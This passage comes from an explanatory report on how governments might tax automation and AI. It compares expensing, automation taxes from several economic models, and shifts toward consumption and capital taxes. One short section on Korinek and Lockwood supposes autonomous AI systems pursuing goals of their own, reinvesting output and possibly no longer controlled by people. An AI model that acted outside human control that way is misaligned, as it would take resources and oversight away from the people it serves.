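Expensing also has to cover every kind of investment, but governments often prefer to choose which kinds to support. According to the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026), they continue to use targeted incentives for research and development, AI, defense and other sectors they consider strategic. The arguments for expensing are hard to apply to an incentive for AI alone, which could easily fall under Georgieva's warning.

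Even a perfectly designed reform leaves one conflict unresolved, because it lowers the tax on machines but not the taxes on workers. In the earlier example, an insurer's claims clerk costs $60,000 a year and takes home $42,000. Suppose software that could do the clerk's work would cost $55,000 a year without the tax on the insurer's investment, and the tax would add 15 percent, or $8,250. At $63,250, the software would cost more than the clerk, so the insurer would keep the clerk until the reform lowered the tax, and then buy the software.

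Whether the reform corrected a distortion or worsened one depends on what the insurer would do if there were no taxes. The clerk would then cost $42,000 for the same take-home pay. The cost of the software would depend on how much of its $55,000 price is taxed labor. If all of it goes to programmers and other staff with the same 30 percent tax wedge as the clerk, the software would cost $38,500 without taxes, and replacing the clerk would be efficient. If the price is almost entirely rent for an AI developer, the software would still cost about $55,000, and the insurer would keep the clerk. Replacing the clerk is efficient only if labor accounts for more than about $43,300 of the price.

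The bakery's mixer was built entirely with taxed labor, so the wage tax did not affect the choice between mixing by hand and by machine. AI services may be very different, because a developer can sell the same model to thousands of firms without hiring thousands of programmers. The Fiscal Monitor's recommendation fits well with Georgieva's call when automation is compared with other investment. But when machines are compared with workers, expensing can further favor machines in a country with high taxes on labor. How often it does so depends on whether firms use cheaper equipment to replace staff or to expand.

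### Whether higher wages reach displaced workers

Supporters of expensing say it benefits workers as well as shareholders. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left US think tank, argues that when profitable firms invest in new capital, they expand production, make workers more productive and support job creation, which leads to higher wages over time. It adds that firms are more likely to hand their profits to shareholders if taxes discourage investment. Wages rise in this way only if employers want people to work with the new equipment. That is true of a second excavator on a building site, which needs a second operator, but not of software that handles claims without a clerk.

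In the United States, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made full expensing permanent for many forms of investment (Brookings, 2026). The Tax Foundation, a research group that has long argued for expensing, judges that among the law's provisions, "expensing provides the most economic growth for the least cost."

The Tax Foundation proposes extending expensing to all capital investment. Its paper *Enact Full Expensing for All Capital Investment* predicts that this would raise wages by 2.2 percent, the capital stock by 5 percent and output by 2.7 percent, and add about 706,000 full-time jobs. Before counting any extra growth, the change would add about $1.37 trillion to US deficits over ten years. With that growth included, deficits would fall slightly, but this depends on firms investing as much as the model predicts. The Progressive Policy Institute supports expensing but warns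 that a growing debt burden would raise inflation, slow growth and wipe out the benefits.

Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Finance Committee, said in the committee's *Working Families Tax Cuts Spur Investment and Innovation* (April 2026) that investment in equipment had accelerated and wages had risen since the law passed. This is weak evidence for the policy, because firms were investing heavily in AI at the time and many would have bought equipment under the old rules too. Wages also rise in most years, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the law without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

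Supporters also apply the argument to AI. When two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Warner, proposed higher taxes on AI, the Tax Foundation objected that making firms deduct data centers more slowly would discourage investment without raising revenue in the long run. It cited research finding that innovators capture only a small part of the benefits of new technology and that most go to the rest of the economy. The insurance company's customers, for instance, might pay lower premiums.

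People worried about automation reply that benefits spread across the economy may not reach the workers who lose their jobs. Suppose the clerk earned $50,000 and finds a new job at $40,000. If expensing raises all wages by 2.2 percent, the clerk gains $880 but still earns about $9,100 less than before. Average pay can still rise if many people's small gains add up to more than a few people's large losses.

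Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem does not refute this reply. It shows that an efficient economy gives the government more to redistribute, but it assumes that the government redistributes as well as it can. In the bakery example, the mixer saves five hours of work whether the government sends its $100 to the bakers or spends it on something else. A legislature that allows expensing but gives displaced workers nothing has adopted only half of the policy that the theorem supports.

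Some supporters of light taxation want to help workers by taxing investment in their skills as lightly as investment in machines. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center in Virginia, argues that US tax rules on education and training date from a time when skills changed slowly and now penalize firms for retraining their staff. If a firm can deduct the full cost of software immediately, the same reasoning would let it deduct the cost of teaching a clerk a new occupation. That would make it cheaper for the insurer to move the clerk to another job in the company, but it would not help a clerk who has already been dismissed.

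## The case for using taxes to slow automation

Some economists consider neutral tax treatment too weak, because treating software and training alike does nothing for a clerk who has already lost a job. They would make automation more expensive than it would be without taxes, at least for a while. They accept the mathematics of the production efficiency theorem but doubt its assumptions. Governments cannot tax every kind of labor at its own rate, and they may have set their existing taxes badly. People who lose a job may also take a long time to find another.

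Four models using US data each drop at least one of these assumptions. In all four, some tax on automation is worthwhile, though in the main calculations the best rate is usually around 5 percent and never much above 13 percent.

### Automation that saves a firm very little

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, agree that a government with the best possible taxes on labor and capital should not interfere with firms' choice of machines. They ask what a government should do when labor taxes are too high and capital taxes too low, which they believe is the case in the United States.

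In their model, production consists of many tasks, ranked by how well people do them compared with machines. Firms use machines for the tasks at one end of the ranking and people for those at the other. At the boundary, the two cost the same, so automating a task near it saves a firm almost nothing, but the person who did the task still loses work. The authors call this "so-so automation".

Suppose the insurer's software costs $58,000 a year and the clerk still costs $60,000, so buying the software saves the insurer $2,000. If the clerk then stays out of work, the government loses $18,000 in income and payroll taxes. The clerk loses too, because a job usually pays more than the worker's time is otherwise worth. Acemoglu and colleagues put that gap at 15 percent, based on how much people's earnings permanently fall after a layoff. For the clerk, that is $6,300 of take-home pay. The insurer's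 $2,000 saving therefore costs the government and the clerk up to $24,300, less any tax the software company pays.

A tax on automation would stop the insurer from making this choice. The authors calculate that the best rate would be 10.15 percent if other US taxes stayed as they were in the 2010s. A firm would then automate a task only if that cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. For the insurer, the saving would have to exceed $6,090, so software costing $50,000 would still replace the clerk. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points, while output would fall by only 0.10 percent. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of 0.09 percent of people's consumption.

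Correcting the general taxes would do more. The authors give these formulas for the best tax rates on capital (τK) and labor (τL):

τK / (1 − τK) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εK)

τL / (1 − τL) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εL) − ϱ / (1 + μ)

Here μ measures how valuable an extra dollar of tax revenue is. The supply elasticities εK and εL are the percentages by which the supply of capital and labor rises when savers and workers keep 1 percent more after tax. The last term, with ϱ at 0.15, corrects for the gap between pay and the value of people's time. Acemoglu and colleagues set εK at 0.65 and εL at 0.7, so the two tax rates would be almost equal without that term. With the term included, the best rates are 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. At those rates, employment would rise by 4.02 percent and welfare by 0.38 percent, and a special tax on automation would serve no purpose.

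The automation tax is thus meant for governments that cannot make this reform. For a government that can adjust capital taxes but not cut labor taxes, the paper recommends taxing automation at 12.9 percent and slightly lowering the general tax on capital. More equipment in tasks that machines already do makes people in other tasks more productive, a point on which the paper and supporters of light investment taxes agree. The paper distinguishes its proposal from a robot tax because the automation tax would spare machines in tasks where they are far better than people.

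The elasticity of capital is the weakest number in the calculation. In comments published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the economist Lawrence Katz suggested that it may exceed 1 because capital moves easily between countries, and Eric Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14. If μ stayed the same, an elasticity of 2 would lower the best capital tax to about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent the authors measured for the 2010s. In practice, μ and the best rate would both rise because the government would have to replace the lost revenue. The authors base their elasticity on studies of wealth taxes, and argue that studies of investment incentives mostly measure firms' demand for capital, not households' supply of it. They find that the US system would still favor capital at an elasticity of 1.

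Advances in AI may undermine another assumption, that firms have already automated every task a machine can do more cheaply. According to a footnote in the paper, the result may fail if automation is limited by what machines can do rather than by what they cost. Suppose no software could handle claims until this year, and the first program that can costs $20,000. The insurer saves $40,000 by replacing the clerk, more than the $24,300 that other people lose. A tax of 10.15 percent would not save the clerk's job, and a tax high enough to save it would do more harm than good.

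### Workers who cannot change occupation

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) start from the problem that the tax system cannot top up wages in one occupation alone, because everyone with the same income must pay the same tax, whatever their job or hours. Their model has routine and non-routine workers, and "robots" means anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive.

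Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, earning $800, while an engineer earns $40 an hour. The government would like to support people who earn $800 a week. But an engineer could cut back to 20 hours, also earn $800, and collect the same support, so the government has to keep it low. A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and reduces demand for engineers. If their wages become $22 and $38, the engineer has to work more than 23 hours to match the routine worker's $880. Cutting back to collect the support is then less attractive, so the government can make it more generous.

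Bill Gates made a different argument when he proposed taxing robots to replace the tax revenue from lost jobs. In the model, automation increases total tax revenue, so there is no loss to make up. But this result does not address Georgieva's worry about the tax base, because all income in the model ends up with workers and none can shift to owners of capital who pay less tax.

Rebelo and colleagues then extend the model over time, assuming that people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. They match the model to US wages and occupations between 1987 and 2017 and calculate the best policy from 2018 onward. The robot tax is 5.1 percent in the first decade, 2.2 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that. It falls because the routine workers who chose their occupation before 2018 gradually retire. Younger people can still choose non-routine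 work, and generous support for routine workers would discourage that choice.

The robot tax is worth 0.21 percent of consumption overall, but older routine workers gain as much as 2.2 percent and older non-routine workers lose about as much. Faster progress does not prolong the tax. If robots get cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015, the tax starts at 5.7 percent, falls to 0.2 percent in the second decade and then disappears, even though non-routine workers come to earn five times as much per hour as routine workers. By then robots are so cheap that doing without them is very costly, and routine workers work so few hours that higher wages hardly help them.

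The conclusion that the tax should end depends on young people being able to choose an occupation that is safe from automation. When the number of people in each occupation was fixed in advance, the robot tax was higher and approached zero only gradually. The model has no machines that replace engineers. If AI also did non-routine work, choosing such work would protect young people less, and the reason for ending the tax after three decades would be weaker.

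### Changing wages before the government taxes them

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that people with the same income must pay the same tax, but they do not need to model which jobs robots do. They argue that the best tax depends on how one more robot changes wages at each point of the pay scale, however firms use the robots. If robots widen pay gaps, taxing them narrows those gaps, so the income tax has to redistribute less. The best rate is higher when each dollar firms spend on robots widens pay gaps more.

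*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots changed wages in US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Its main result is a robot tax of 4.28 percent, and other reasonable assumptions give about 3.8 to 6.4 percent. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?*, which reported on the journal article in December 2022, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. In it, Werning says that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

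The same method gives a tax of only 0.07 percent on Chinese imports. The imports had an effect on pay gaps similar to that of robots, but Americans spent far more on them, so each dollar spent widened the gaps less. Firms now spend so much on AI that the justified tax on each dollar will be small unless AI's effect on pay gaps is correspondingly large. If AI narrowed pay gaps by taking over well-paid work, the same reasoning would justify a subsidy.

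The best tax also falls as machines improve, at least in a simplified version of the model. More robots increase inequality, but each additional robot adds less to it. Costinot told MIT News that even a government that cares deeply about redistribution could be right to lower the tax as robots become more common.

Costinot and Werning found one situation that could call for a very high tax on machines, in which the income tax is stuck at 27 percent. Depending on how much they assumed the government cared about the poor, the best policy ranged from an 11 percent subsidy on machines to a tax of more than 125 percent. The subsidy or tax makes up for an income tax that redistributes too much or too little. But it is a poor substitute, because reforming the income tax as well would bring gains many times larger.

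### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The models that rely on redistribution trade some efficiency for more equality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can be efficient, even if the government does not care about equality. In their model, displaced workers take time to find new jobs and face limits on borrowing in the meantime.

A displaced worker's income falls and later partly recovers. A loan would let the worker spread the loss over many years, but banks seldom lend to people without a job. For example, slower automation might give a displaced clerk $1,000 more this year and $1,200 less next year. A clerk who cannot pay this month's rent may want that exchange, even though $1,000 would grow to only $1,060 at 6 percent interest. Firms automate too quickly because they use the market interest rate to decide how fast to automate, and that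 rate does not reflect how badly displaced workers need money early on.

In the paper's main calculation, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over ten years and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, the transition takes 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, leaving an overall gain of 0.20 percent.

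The IMF's economists would rather help displaced workers through unemployment insurance, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a temporary tax on automation is worthwhile even with unemployment benefits and a progressive income tax in place. To help displaced workers as much through wage supplements alone, the government would have to give the average one about $20,000. Beraja and Zorzi point out that the total would be far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. But that program's small size reflects what Congress has been willing to spend more than whether supplements are good value. Slowing automation also leaves other workers and new generations worse off, though their loss doesn't appear in any budget.

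### Small taxes that mostly fade

| Model | Assumption it drops | Best tax on automation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Labor and capital taxes are already right | 10.15% to 13.07% | As long as those taxes stay wrong |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Each kind of labor can have its own tax rate | 5.1%, then 2.2% and 0.6% | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Each kind of labor can have its own tax rate | About 3.8% to 6.4% | Falls as machines improve |
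| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers find jobs at once and can borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since Acemoglu and colleagues would tax machines only in tasks near the boundary between human and machine work, but all are small next to the taxes on a worker. A 5 percent tax on software that costs $50,000 is $2,500, while the clerk's employer pays $10,000 in payroll tax. A software tax this small changes a firm's decision only when the worker and the machine cost nearly the same, so it would do little to stop AI from replacing people at a fraction of their cost.

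The average gains are also small. For someone who spends $50,000 a year, a gain of 0.09 to 0.21 percent is worth $45 to $105. The better argument for these taxes is that they help people who would otherwise lose a great deal.

The taxes proposed by Rebelo and colleagues and by Beraja and Zorzi fade because both pairs of assumptions concern people caught in a transition, who eventually retire or find other work. The tax proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues could be permanent, because it offsets a fault in the tax system that may never go away. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer also find a case for a lasting tax in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*. They model what workers would choose by majority vote, and find that capital should be taxed more than labor in the long run to fund a partial basic income. However, that tax falls on all capital, and its purpose is to share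 the proceeds of automation rather than to slow it.

A temporary tax may also be hard to end. Rebelo and colleagues calculated that a plan beginning in 1988 would have started with a robot tax of 9.1 percent and abolished it by 2018, but their plan beginning in 2018 starts with a tax of 5.1 percent. Part of the reason 2018 still has a tax in the second plan is that nothing like the first plan had steered young people away from routine jobs after 1988. They also show that every later government would be tempted to restart the tax, because by then more workers would have made career choices they could not undo. Young people who expect this have less reason to avoid routine work. And if AI takes over claims handling in one decade and accounting in the next, there may always be newly displaced workers with a good case for help.

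### Deciding which machines to tax

A legislature has to define automation before taxing it. The studies behind Costinot and Werning's estimate count industrial robots, defined as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machines. That covers a welding arm in a car factory but not the software that replaces a claims clerk. Rebelo and colleagues' definition, anything that replaces routine workers and helps others, would cover the software, but a tax inspector would have to visit the insurer to find out whether the software had replaced anyone.

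Acemoglu and colleagues' tax would be even harder to write into law, because it depends on how much better a machine is than a person at each task. In his comment on their paper, Katz objected that the categories in tax law do not show what happens to workers, and that firms would relabel what they bought. The IMF's economists would make the same two objections in 2024.

Zwick pointed out that firms already do this. After the United States let companies deduct the cost of equipment faster than the cost of buildings, consultants began to specialize in reclassifying parts of new buildings as short-lived assets. These consultants now have a professional society and a code of ethics. Zwick was unsure what an automation tax would do for workers but confident that it would create more work for accountants.

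One way around the problem would be to tax a firm more if it cut staff after investing, whatever machines it bought. Katz doubted that this would work, because many other things affect employment. A firm that bought new computers and then cut staff because it lost its biggest customer would look as if it had automated. He preferred subsidizing the wages of workers at risk or training them.

Acemoglu and colleagues' own calculations lend him some support. They compared the US capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other ways of using the same revenue:

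| Use of the revenue | Increase in employment | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cuts, as enacted | 1.01% | $162,851 |
| Capital tax cuts with an automation tax | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| Labor tax cuts | 3.56% | $45,954 |

Cutting taxes on labor creates the most jobs of the three and doesn't require defining a robot. The authors would answer that the better reform may be politically impossible, in which case an automation tax is worth considering. But a legislature that cannot agree to cut payroll taxes may also struggle to agree on which software counts as automation.

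### What governments have tried

South Korea reduced the tax credits it gave firms for investing in automation. People often call this the first robot tax, but it is a cut in a subsidy. In a hypothetical case where a robot costs $100,000 and the credit falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, the firm pays $97,000 instead of $95,000, which is still less than the full price. Even supporters of neutral tax treatment could approve of such a cut. It also avoids much of the problem of defining automation, because a government that offers a credit for automation equipment must already have decided what qualifies.

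Beraja and Zorzi cite the South Korean change as evidence that such policies exist, but they do not estimate its effect on jobs or robot purchases. The example therefore shows that a government can reduce the incentive to automate, but not that doing so protects workers. Their other examples cover only specific machines that an inspector can easily recognize. Nevada imposed an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. European Union policymakers considered a general robot tax but did not enact one, according to MIT News.

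More recently, Senators Wyden and Warner have proposed higher taxes on AI in the United States, and the debate in Bangkok covered taxes on chips, computing power and AI services. Chips and data centers are easier to count than displaced workers. But a tax on computing power would cost a laboratory searching for new drugs as much as an insurer replacing its clerks, if both used the same amount. A tax on AI services would apply closer to the point of use, though a firm could avoid it by running its own model.

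The four models offer little support for using such broad levies to protect jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues want to tax machines only where they barely outperform people, and in some cases would also lower taxes on other capital. A levy on all computing power would discourage the most valuable uses of AI along with the least valuable. It might still be a sensible way to raise revenue, but that would need a separate argument.

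### Foreign competition and slower growth

If one country taxes automation and others do not, it may lose business to them. In his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues, Katz cited French research by Philippe Aghion and others, which found that automation increased employment in industries facing international competition, even for less-skilled workers, but not in other industries. A tax meant to save jobs could therefore reduce employment in the industries that face such competition. For example, a car-parts factory that puts off buying robots may keep its welders for a year and then lose its orders to a factory abroad.

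Acemoglu and colleagues see the risk that capital will leave as a reason for an automation tax. If a government is afraid to raise its general tax on capital, they calculate that it should tax automation at 13.07 percent and use the revenue to cut labor taxes slightly, which would raise employment by 1.96 percent. This may work for a supermarket, which cannot move its checkouts abroad, but it does not help the car-parts factory. Nevada's and Geneva's measures avoid this problem because both cover services that customers use on the spot.

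Slowing automation also delays some of its benefits. Katz gave the example of self-driving trucks. A government might tax them because it expects them to replace many drivers and save little. But they might eventually make transport so much cheaper or faster that farmers could sell fresh food in distant cities, creating new markets and more jobs in local delivery. A tax could delay those changes, which nobody could identify in advance.

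Supporters reply that the taxes they propose are too small to do much economic harm. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, output falls by only 0.10 percent, and in Beraja and Zorzi's, the transition still happens but takes longer. Neither result settles Katz's objection, because models cannot easily include the loss of markets that do not yet exist.

Acemoglu and colleagues also reply that research on automation may crowd out other inventions. Engineers who work on replacing claims clerks are not developing tools that would let clerks do something new. If past taxes have pushed research too far toward automation, they argue, a government should discourage such research for a time and subsidize the creation of new tasks for people. They did not estimate the size of this effect.

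## The case for moving taxes away from labor

The automation taxes that economists have modeled would do little for public finances. A 5 percent tax on the insurer's software would replace only about a seventh of the $18,000 in taxes the government loses if the clerk stays out of work. Some economists are therefore less concerned about the decision to automate than about the lost tax revenue. They would let firms automate and raise more money from consumption, rents or the owners of capital.

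### How much revenue is at risk

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In Britain, income taxes bring in more than a quarter of all tax receipts, and National Insurance, a payroll tax, about 16 percent, according to *IMF boss issues warning on ‘tax erosion’ from AI* (Alencar, 2026).

When a job disappears, the tax revenue a government loses depends on where the money goes. Suppose the insurer pays a domestic software company $50,000 to do the clerk's work, and nearly all of that is profit. The insurer saves $10,000, so the two companies together earn about $60,000 more profit and, at a 25 percent tax rate, pay about $15,000 on it. That is only about $3,000 less than the government collected when it taxed the clerk. If the software company is abroad and pays its tax there, the government collects just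 $2,500, on the insurer's saving, and loses $15,500.

In the Windfall Trust scenario reported by bangkokbiznews, AI displaces 30 percent of workers, and profits moving abroad likewise roughly double the revenue loss, to about 8 percent. The organization's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Over ten years, revenue is roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15 percent under the least favorable. Including support for displaced workers, the net decline reaches 28 percent. The model also allows for gains that governments cannot tax. If a chatbot gives free legal advice that used to cost $300, the client saves $300, but there is no longer a fee to tax.

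*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, simulates how U.S. federal revenue would change if AI displaced 10 percent of the workforce or all of it. In the simulations, losing high-paid jobs hurts revenue most, and higher corporate profits do not make up the loss unless Congress raises corporate tax rates significantly.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) considers the danger to tax revenue exaggerated. Growth raises revenue every year, so ITIF calculates that the US labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for revenue to fall. Even then, growth would make up the loss a year later unless the share kept falling. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year.

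This is a good argument against a sudden collapse, but a slow decline could still cause trouble. If 30 percent of workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and their pay went to owners of capital, the labor share would fall from 57 to about 40 percent, or less than 2 points a year. By ITIF's reasoning, revenue could keep rising in dollars throughout. It would still grow more slowly than the economy, while more people needed support.

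In FT中文网's *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, Arun Advani, who directs a tax research center at the University of Warwick, said government finances might also improve. If AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, wages and consumption could rise while public services become cheaper to run.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the fullest case for new tax bases in *Public finance in the age of AI*. They consider a more extreme future, asking what governments should tax if machines become able to do essentially all economically valuable work, but they do not claim this future is certain.

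In stage 1, people earn less and less from work, but they still own the machines and consume most of what the machines produce. In stage 2, autonomous AI systems also absorb a growing share of output, for instance by building data centers and power plants, and less of it reaches people. The most useful tax changes at each stage:

| | Tax on labor | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
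| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI developer. Korinek and Lockwood disclose this and state that Anthropic had no input into their analysis and no right to review their recommendations. They oppose taxing data centers for now, which would suit such a company, but they would also tax AI services sold to consumers. Anthropic has acknowledged that the taxes they discuss would affect its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

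### Why consumption taxes come first

Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a government could ever collect from labor, as a share of output:

Rmax / Y = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of national income, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes on it rise. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
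|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Taxes in the United States come to about 25 percent of output. If labor's share of output fell to 30 percent, taxes on labor could barely raise that much, even at a rate of 87 percent. But these are shares of output, and if AI made the economy several times larger, labor taxes might bring in more dollars than they do now.

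A consumption tax would still work, because the owners of the machines pay it when they spend their profits. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate τC has the same effect as a tax of τC / (1 + τC) on wages plus a one-time tax at the same rate on existing wealth. A 25 percent tax on purchases is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. A worker who earns $50,000 and saves nothing can buy $40,000 worth of goods under either system. An heir with $1 million and no job would pay nothing under a wage tax alone, but could buy only $800,000 worth of goods under the consumption tax.

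The heir pays the same rate whether they spend the money now or in thirty years, so a consumption tax does not penalize saving as a yearly tax on returns does. In the model, a government can always replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This result assumes, among other things, that everyone can borrow freely. The one-time tax on wealth would also fall on retirees who saved from wages the government had already taxed.

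In an economy with no labor, the model has no upper limit on the consumption tax. The government could raise it until equal payments to everyone paid for nearly all consumption, without reducing output. Korinek and Lockwood do not expect this to work in practice, because people would evade a very high tax or avoid it by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Once the consumption tax reached its practical limit, they would add a tax on the normal return to capital. They calculate that replacing every US tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

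Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School thinks this shift would be fairly easy. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), a response to an earlier draft of their paper, he points out that most rich countries already have a VAT. Even the US income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households, because they can deduct many kinds of saving. He worries more about what displaced workers will do. The government in Korinek and Lockwood's paper sends everyone the same payment, but Weinzierl would consider large subsidies for work, including work that pays little today but gives people a sense of purpose.

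### AI for households and AI for firms

Korinek and Lockwood apply the production efficiency theorem to AI, so they would base the tax on who uses a service. They would tax a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner in stage 1, but exempt the same chatbot when an insurer uses it to handle claims. A tax on business use would raise the insurer's costs and make some productive uses of AI unprofitable. If the insurer's customers were other firms, the tax would also build up along the chain of production.

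Korinek and Lockwood reject taxes on robots and computing hardware at this stage for the same reason, and compare a tax on computing power to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Several American proposals from 2026 do not distinguish between households and firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists, among others, a 10 percent surcharge on the price of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and a 3 percent levy on revenue from model usage. As described there, both would apply to AI that firms use in production.

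Supporters of automation taxes find it hardest to accept that, under the exemption, the tax does not influence the insurer's choice between a clerk and software. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a firm laying off staff also deprives other firms of customers and does not bear that cost itself. By this argument, a government should tax business use rather than exempt it. Korinek and Lockwood focus on raising revenue and discuss such arguments only briefly. They accept that a tax on labor-replacing technology could steer inventors toward tools that help workers, but expect this to stop working once labor has lost most of its value.

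They would tax rents heavily at every stage, including rents from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly power in AI. But a rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

### Taxing AI systems that reinvest what they earn

A consumption tax raises little revenue if hardly anyone consumes the output. Korinek and Lockwood think this could happen if AI systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. They would make a tax on AI capital the main source of revenue only in that situation.

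They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes more this year, people consume more now, but less capital remains to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people put on consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

Suppose an AI system starts the year with $1 trillion and ends it with $1.2 trillion, after its own spending. A 4 percent tax on the whole amount gives people $48 billion to consume, nearly a quarter of the year's growth. The remaining $1.152 trillion stays invested, so at the same growth rate the next year's tax raises about 15 percent more. If people care more about keeping their consumption even over time, the best tax rate at this growth rate is about 11 percent, because they will be much richer later and can afford to take more now.

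Weinzierl questions the model's assumption that an AI system would pay taxes even if people no longer controlled it. If people were still in control, he sees no great obstacle to taxing it, because most countries already tax profits, dividends and capital gains. He adds that taxing the owners of AI might help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax models leave out.

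### Countries that import their AI

Korinek and Lockwood's model has only one economy, so the owners of AI spend their money where the government can tax it. A country that buys AI from abroad can tax its own residents' purchases, but the foreign owners spend their profits elsewhere. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the foreign-owned share of AI's intellectual property determines which taxes a government can use to tax the gains from AI.

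Participants in the IMF's December 2025 scenario exercise came to a similar view. They compared a slow and a fast spread of AI over five years, assuming in both cases that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants expected the labor tax base to shrink, most of all if AI spread quickly, and thought countries that mainly consume AI services would have the most difficulty. Higher corporate taxes might replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move and countries compete for it.

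Participants recommended capturing more economic rent through taxes, avoiding blunt robot taxes, and taxing capital income more at the level of individuals. A company can usually shift its profits abroad more easily than its shareholders can move abroad. Taxing shareholders helps the countries where they live, but not a country that has neither the AI developers nor their owners. Participants also wanted social protection to depend less on having a job.

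The agreement between this exercise and the other work is weaker evidence than it looks, because Korinek co-organized the workshop and experts from the Windfall Trust helped design the exercise.

A country acting alone has few good options, so much of this literature calls for international cooperation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that capital taxes would often require international agreement, because capital moves far more easily than labor. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide corporate tax and notes that the largest digital multinationals pay tax at rates well below the OECD average of 20.2 percent. Such a tax would need the consent of the countries where those companies are based, and those countries have the most to lose from it.

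### The burden on poorer households

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households because those households spend more of what they earn. Under a 10 percent tax on all spending, a household that earns $30,000 and spends it all pays $3,000, or 10 percent of its income. A household that earns $300,000 and spends half pays $15,000, or 5 percent of its income.

Korinek and Lockwood reply that taxes and benefits should be judged by their combined effect. If the government sent each of these households $3,000, the poorer one would pay nothing on balance and the richer one 4 percent of its income, and the government would still keep $12,000. Governments could also tax consumption at progressive rates by having people report their income, subtract what they saved, and pay a higher rate the more they spent.

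Both replies work in principle, though a legislature could pass the tax and leave out the payments. Who loses also depends heavily on which tax the new one replaces. If a consumption tax replaces a flat payroll tax, a worker who spends everything they earn loses little, but a pensioner or an unemployed person, who paid no payroll tax, loses unless benefits rise.

Other proposals would tax the owners of capital directly. In August, ITEP (2026) published options for Congress without endorsing any single AI tax. They include stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations, taxes to address problems such as job displacement and data centers' energy use, and a public investment fund that would hold stock in large AI companies. OpenAI has called for governments to rely less on payroll-based taxes and more on taxes on corporations and capital gains but named no rates, according to City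 AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

Korinek and Lockwood also like the idea of a public fund. It would earn little if AI stalled and a great deal if AI took over most work, which is when the government would need the money.

### How far this agrees with Georgieva

Georgieva shares the worry about revenue. In her October article she wrote that countries will need "tax systems designed for the AI era" and that policymakers face hard choices because debt is already high. Alencar read this as a suggestion to shift taxes from labor to areas such as land or investment, but the sentences he quotes mention neither.

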